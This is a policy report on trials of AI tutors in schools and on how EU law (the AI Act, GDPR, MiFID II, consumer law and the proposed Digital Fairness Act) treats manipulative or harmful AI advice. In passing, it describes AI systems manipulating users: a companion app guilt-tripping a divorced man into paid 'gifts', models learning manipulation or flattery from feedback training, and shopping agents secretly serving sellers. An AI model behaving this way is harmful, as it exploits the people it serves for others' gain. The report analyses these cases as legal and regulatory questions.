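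The best test of adaptation was a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools, described in *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (Needleman, 2026). Every student had the same chatbot and materials. A random half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem based on the student's results and conversations with the chatbot.

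Students given problems in an adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam without devices, according to AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*. Beginners gained most. The adaptive group spent more time, made more attempts and had better conversations with the chatbot, but did not complete more problems or harder ones. AEI cites an estimate that the gain equals six to nine months of schooling, which seems generous for an effect of this size in one course.

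This is better evidence for personalisation than the persuasion and advice trials produced, perhaps because the record was directly relevant. A tutor that knows Sam mishandles brackets can tell exactly which problem to set next.

### What happens when schools adopt them

Pupils need a reason to use an AI tutor that won't give them answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The schools set it to coach pupils rather than give answers. Pupils assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as pupils typically gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

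Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Khanmigo teaches a pupil who really talks to it.

Pupils often use AI tutors less than planned. Jacobson (2026), in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, cites a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools had planned for an hour. In Utah, only 249 of 8,036 young children at risk of falling behind in reading used Amira, a popular AI reading tutor, for the recommended time. They did better than similar children who did not use it, but children who stick with a programme may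 be the ones who would have improved anyway. New Mexico pays about $2.7 million a year for Amira, whose chief executive says many independent studies have found benefits.

Learners used help too much in the Turkish trial and the chess study, but barely used it in Tennessee. The difference makes sense if many pupils want answers more than explanations. It creates a problem for schools because, although staff in the Turkish classrooms stopped pupils from opening other websites, a pupil at home who dislikes Khanmigo's questions can ask an ordinary chatbot instead.

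One remedy is to give pupils help without waiting for them to ask. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried this with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in the same Tennessee district, using a maths program called NUMI. Its AI tutor appeared beside the exercise and walked pupils through their mistakes. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so they could not advance by copying a single answer.

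The rule alone made pupils practise more but did not clearly improve their results a week later. Pupils who had both the rule and the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first skill they had practised than pupils with the rule alone, but the difference was only marginally significant. There was essentially no difference on the matching skill they had not practised. Pupils with the AI tutor also answered fewer questions and took longer over each, the reverse of the pattern in the ALEKS records of students working unsupervised.

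A three-point gain is modest, but it came from a single 50-minute class. In FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, Oreopoulos said the result offers "at least some hints" that AI is better than no AI. The next test should run for a full school year, because pupils who put up with a slow, insistent tutor for one lesson may find ways around it over time.

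## European Union law on manipulation, automated decisions and advice

No American or British rule described so far would stop an ordinary chatbot from giving a pupil the answer when the school's tutor gives only hints. The European Union (EU) has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, alongside older laws on personal data, investment firms and unfair selling. These laws cover manipulation, automated decisions about people, and advice from licensed firms. They do much less about honest but bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

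### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The legislators explained that delays in technical standards and national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* give the current dates.

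| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaking the bans | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, including education, credit and insurance | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

### The two bans on manipulation

Article 5 contains both bans. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July amendments did not change their wording. An authority has to prove every element of a ban.

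| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique or vulnerability | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion of behaviour | The system aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision; the person decides differently as a result | The system aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
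| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely, to the person, another person or a group | Actual or reasonably likely, to the person or another person |

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones use false or misleading information. The European Commission accepts in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) that a model can also learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example through training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues produced this fault in simulated therapy chats.

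The Act covers a manipulative system's effect as well as its objective. Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm as long as the manipulation caused it. Lawyers disagree about what the guidelines say on intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets them as requiring that the developer or the company using the system intended significant harm, which is hard to reconcile with the Act.

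The vulnerability ban does not cover every kind of vulnerability. The Commission's guidelines give the example of using AI to aim ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. The models that Wu and colleagues told to promote payday lenders to users in financial distress came close to this. But the Commission excludes loneliness, because anyone can feel lonely and it is not a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting a lonely person can break this ban only if the person is also, for instance, elderly, disabled or deep in debt, though the ban on manipulative techniques could still apply.

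Distortion is easier to prove for a population than for one person. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, shoppers were more than twice as likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant was instructed to persuade them. The persuasion therefore probably caused more than half of those shoppers' sponsored choices, but nobody can say which ones. An authority that ran a similar trial on a commercial assistant would have good evidence of distortion, while a customer who could prove only their own purchase would have very little.

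Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it may build up over time. The Commission's guidelines list factors for judging whether it is significant, including how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. If a million people each lost €30 to a manipulative assistant, no individual loss would be significant, but the €30 million total might count as harm to a group. That argument is harder to make under the vulnerability ban, because its text doesn't mention harm to groups, although the preamble does.

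Recital 29 also protects ordinary advertising that complies with the law. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher of the two is the maximum. The guidelines are not binding, and authorities assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page on the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

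### Disclosure and high-risk uses

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required developers of systems that talk to people to make sure users know by the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This prevents a sales bot from posing as a human, but it would do little about advice from ChatGPT, whose users already know what it is. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that such a label does not make advice less influential. Article 50 does not require disclosure of a chatbot's hidden instructions or the contents of its memory.

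Annex III lists the high-risk uses. They include:

- **Education:** deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned (including to steer their learning), deciding what level of education suits them, and watching for cheating in tests.
- **Credit:** assessing whether a person is creditworthy, except when the purpose is to detect fraud.
- **Insurance:** assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health cover.

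From December 2027, developers of such systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, and design the systems so that a human can oversee them. This oversight does not necessarily require a human to review every answer before the user sees it. Some systems on the list can be exempt from these duties if they do only a minor task and do not profile people.

The list does not include investment, shopping or relationship advice. An AI system that refuses James a credit card would be high-risk, but one that tells him to invest his inheritance instead of paying off his existing card would not.

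The results are odd in education too. A tutor that tests pupils and chooses their next problem, like the one that raised exam scores in Taipei, would probably be high-risk in a European school. A plain chatbot that gives pupils answers without evaluating them would probably not be, even though this kind of tool lowered exam marks in Turkey. The stricter duties make some sense, because a wrong evaluation could hold a pupil back for months, but they could also push schools towards the less effective tool.

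Article 5 also bans AI that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices. An AI tutor could therefore call a teacher if it detects irritation in a pupil's typed replies, but not if it detects irritation from the pupil's face on a webcam.

### Decisions about people and advice to people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts some automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An online loan refusal is the standard example. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.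 In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human step in, and can contest the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice broadened the meaning of "decision" in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision, and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

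Chatbot advice probably does not count as a decision in the way SCHUFA's score did, even if it is as influential as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, where most people said they had followed it. In both cases a person relies on a machine's answer, but the lender used SCHUFA's score to decide about somebody else, who had no say. A user who follows a chatbot's advice makes the choice herself, even if carelessly.

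Article 22 fits an agent that acts alone better than a system that only gives advice. If an agent closed a customer's savings account under standing instructions, its provider could probably rely on the contract or the customer's consent to justify the automated decision, but the customer could then demand that a human review it. Other parts of the GDPR also apply to advice. Users can get a copy of the personal data in a chatbot's memory, have mistakes corrected, and stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing.

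The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. It allows most automated decisions, with safeguards, but keeps stricter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### Investment advice

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires anyone who gives investment advice professionally to have a licence. It defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular investments, so tailoring matters more than under the older British test for unlicensed firms. The firm must assess whether the recommendation suits the client, much as in Britain, and explain in writing why it does. A firm that automates the advice remains fully responsible for the assessment.

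On May 30, 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained how these duties apply to AI. It told firms that they must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and that their boards remain responsible. Its statement also covered staff who use outside tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. ESMA warned about over-reliance, false answers and models whose reasoning nobody can explain, and it expected firms to test and monitor their systems. ESMA addressed the statement to licensed firms, so it did not settle when a general-purpose chatbot needs a licence.

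### Unfair selling and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The AI Act leaves consumer law in place, and consumer law is easier to apply to most sales talk. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading claims, misleading omissions and aggressive selling that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. It does not require proof of significant harm. Aggressive selling includes exploiting a serious misfortune that the trader knows about. The directive also bans traders from hiding payments for a higher ranking in search results, which would probably apply to the shop that ranked the Birch laptop first because of its commission.

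On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep the directive's main prohibitions and apply directly in all 27 member states. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

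Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome two clarifications that matter for chatbots. Continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision, so the law could cover a companion app that manipulates people into talking for longer, even if it sells them nothing. People could also count as vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, not just their age or disability. However, these circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair their judgement, and ordinary loneliness might not qualify.

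The proposal recognises that some AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but its main remedy is to let users turn off the features involved. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately test and profit from. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Her objection is especially strong for flattery, because people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them and are unlikely to look for a way to turn that off.

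The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further in regulating shopping agents. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that consumers would choose whether to approve every purchase, approve only some kinds, or let the agent buy alone. A duty to provide information is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents" that also serve sellers. These rules would cover software that can make contracts for the consumer, even if the consumer approves each one, but not an adviser that can only recommend products.

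None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text comes into force. If negotiations took about two years, as they did for the Digital Services Act, the rules would start to apply in late 2029.

### Three invented cases

Lena, who lives in Leipzig, has €15,000 for the deposit on a flat she wants to buy next year. A chatbot that has this information tells her to put the money into a particular technology fund, whose value then falls by 30%.

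Marek, recently divorced, talks to a companion app every night. When he tries to leave, the app writes that it will be lonely without him, then offers a paid "gift" that keeps the conversation going. He spends €50 a week for a year, a total of €2,600.

Sam's parents pay €15 a month for a maths tutor advertised as raising exam marks. It gives him the answers, and his marks fall.

| Case | Most useful rule | Who must prove what | Likely remedy |
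|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, licensed firm | Suitability under MiFID II | Lena proves unsuitable advice and a loss; the firm must produce its assessment | Compensation, through a court or complaints body |
| Lena, unlicensed chatbot | The licence requirement | The regulator or Lena proves that the company gave investment advice professionally; Lena also proves that it caused her loss | An order to stop; possibly compensation under national law |
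| Marek | The ban on aggressive selling | Marek or an authority proves pressure that was likely to change his decisions | Compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract; fines |
| Sam | Rules on misleading ads and faulty digital services | His parents point to the claim and the failure; the company must back up its claim and show that the service matched the contract | A correction, price reduction or cancellation |

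Lena's strongest claim would be against a licensed firm. She would have had about €15,300 in a savings account paying 2%, and she has €10,500 in the fund, so she could claim roughly €4,800. German courts generally presume that clients would have followed correct advice, so she would not have to prove what she would otherwise have done.

Even if the advice came from an unlicensed general-purpose chatbot, it would still look like investment advice, because it names a fund and draws on Lena's circumstances. German courts have let investors recover losses from firms that operated without a required licence, but no court appears to have applied this to a chatbot. The manipulation bans would not help Lena unless she could show more than an honest mistake, and Article 22 would not help because she made the investment herself.

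Less would have to be proved in Marek's case under consumer law than under the AI Act. To use the AI Act, an authority would have to prove that the app's messages were a manipulative technique, that they appreciably impaired his judgement, and that €2,600 was significant harm for him. Under consumer law, it is enough to prove the pressure and its likely effect on his purchases. If he relies on the rule about exploiting a misfortune, he must also show that the company knew about the divorce. Its chatbot may have saved that fact in memory, and he can use the GDPR to get a copy of the saved data. Courts have not yet decided whether a company "knows" what its software has stored.

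Sam's parents have a stronger legal position than the weak regulation of tutors suggests, but only because the company promised better marks. Under EU law on digital services, the company must prove that a subscription service matched the contract while it ran. A full refund for a year would be €180, which would not make up for the maths Sam failed to learn. If he had used a free chatbot that promised nothing about learning, his parents would probably have no claim.

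Product liability law could help in a few other cases. From December 9, 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses like Lena's. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine under either manipulation ban. The July amendments clarified who supervises the largest chatbots. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A national authority can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. Since July 27, 2026, approved consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective cases over violations of the AI Act.

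Older laws have produced more results. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped the companion app Replika from using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the app's developer €5 million, mainly for lacking a legal basis to use the data and failing to check ages. Italy's consumer authority investigated the chatbot company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about false answers, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 because it rejected credit card applications automatically and did not properly explain the decisions.

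These cases concerned personal data, warnings and automated refusals. None required an authority to prove that a chatbot had changed someone's decision, which is the hardest part of a manipulation case.

### Whether the law asks for too much harm or too little

Critics who find the AI Act too weak object mainly to its requirement of significant harm. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that manipulation often does its damage gradually, with no single event serious enough to pass a threshold. The final preamble includes harm that accumulates, but only the company has all the conversations needed to add it up. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues more broadly in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* that current law does too little about unfair digital practices.

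Other critics think the EU already regulates too much. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on major parts of the Act, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back innovation. Their complaint has some merit when applied to advice. A developer cannot easily tell whether a persuasive answer will "appreciably" impair a decision, and a mistake could cost it 7% of its turnover. As in Britain, a cautious company might respond by refusing to answer such questions altogether.

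The threshold is defensible for a ban with such large fines, because consumer law already covers smaller harms. Lowering it would give Marek a second way to get a result he can probably get already. Critics of over-regulation have a stronger case about the high-risk list, which could burden a careful tutor more than a careless one. But easing the high-risk duties would not help Lena, and neither would a lower harm threshold, since nobody manipulated her. ESMA could help her more by publishing sample chatbot answers marked to show which ones need a licence, and it could do so as easily as the FCA.
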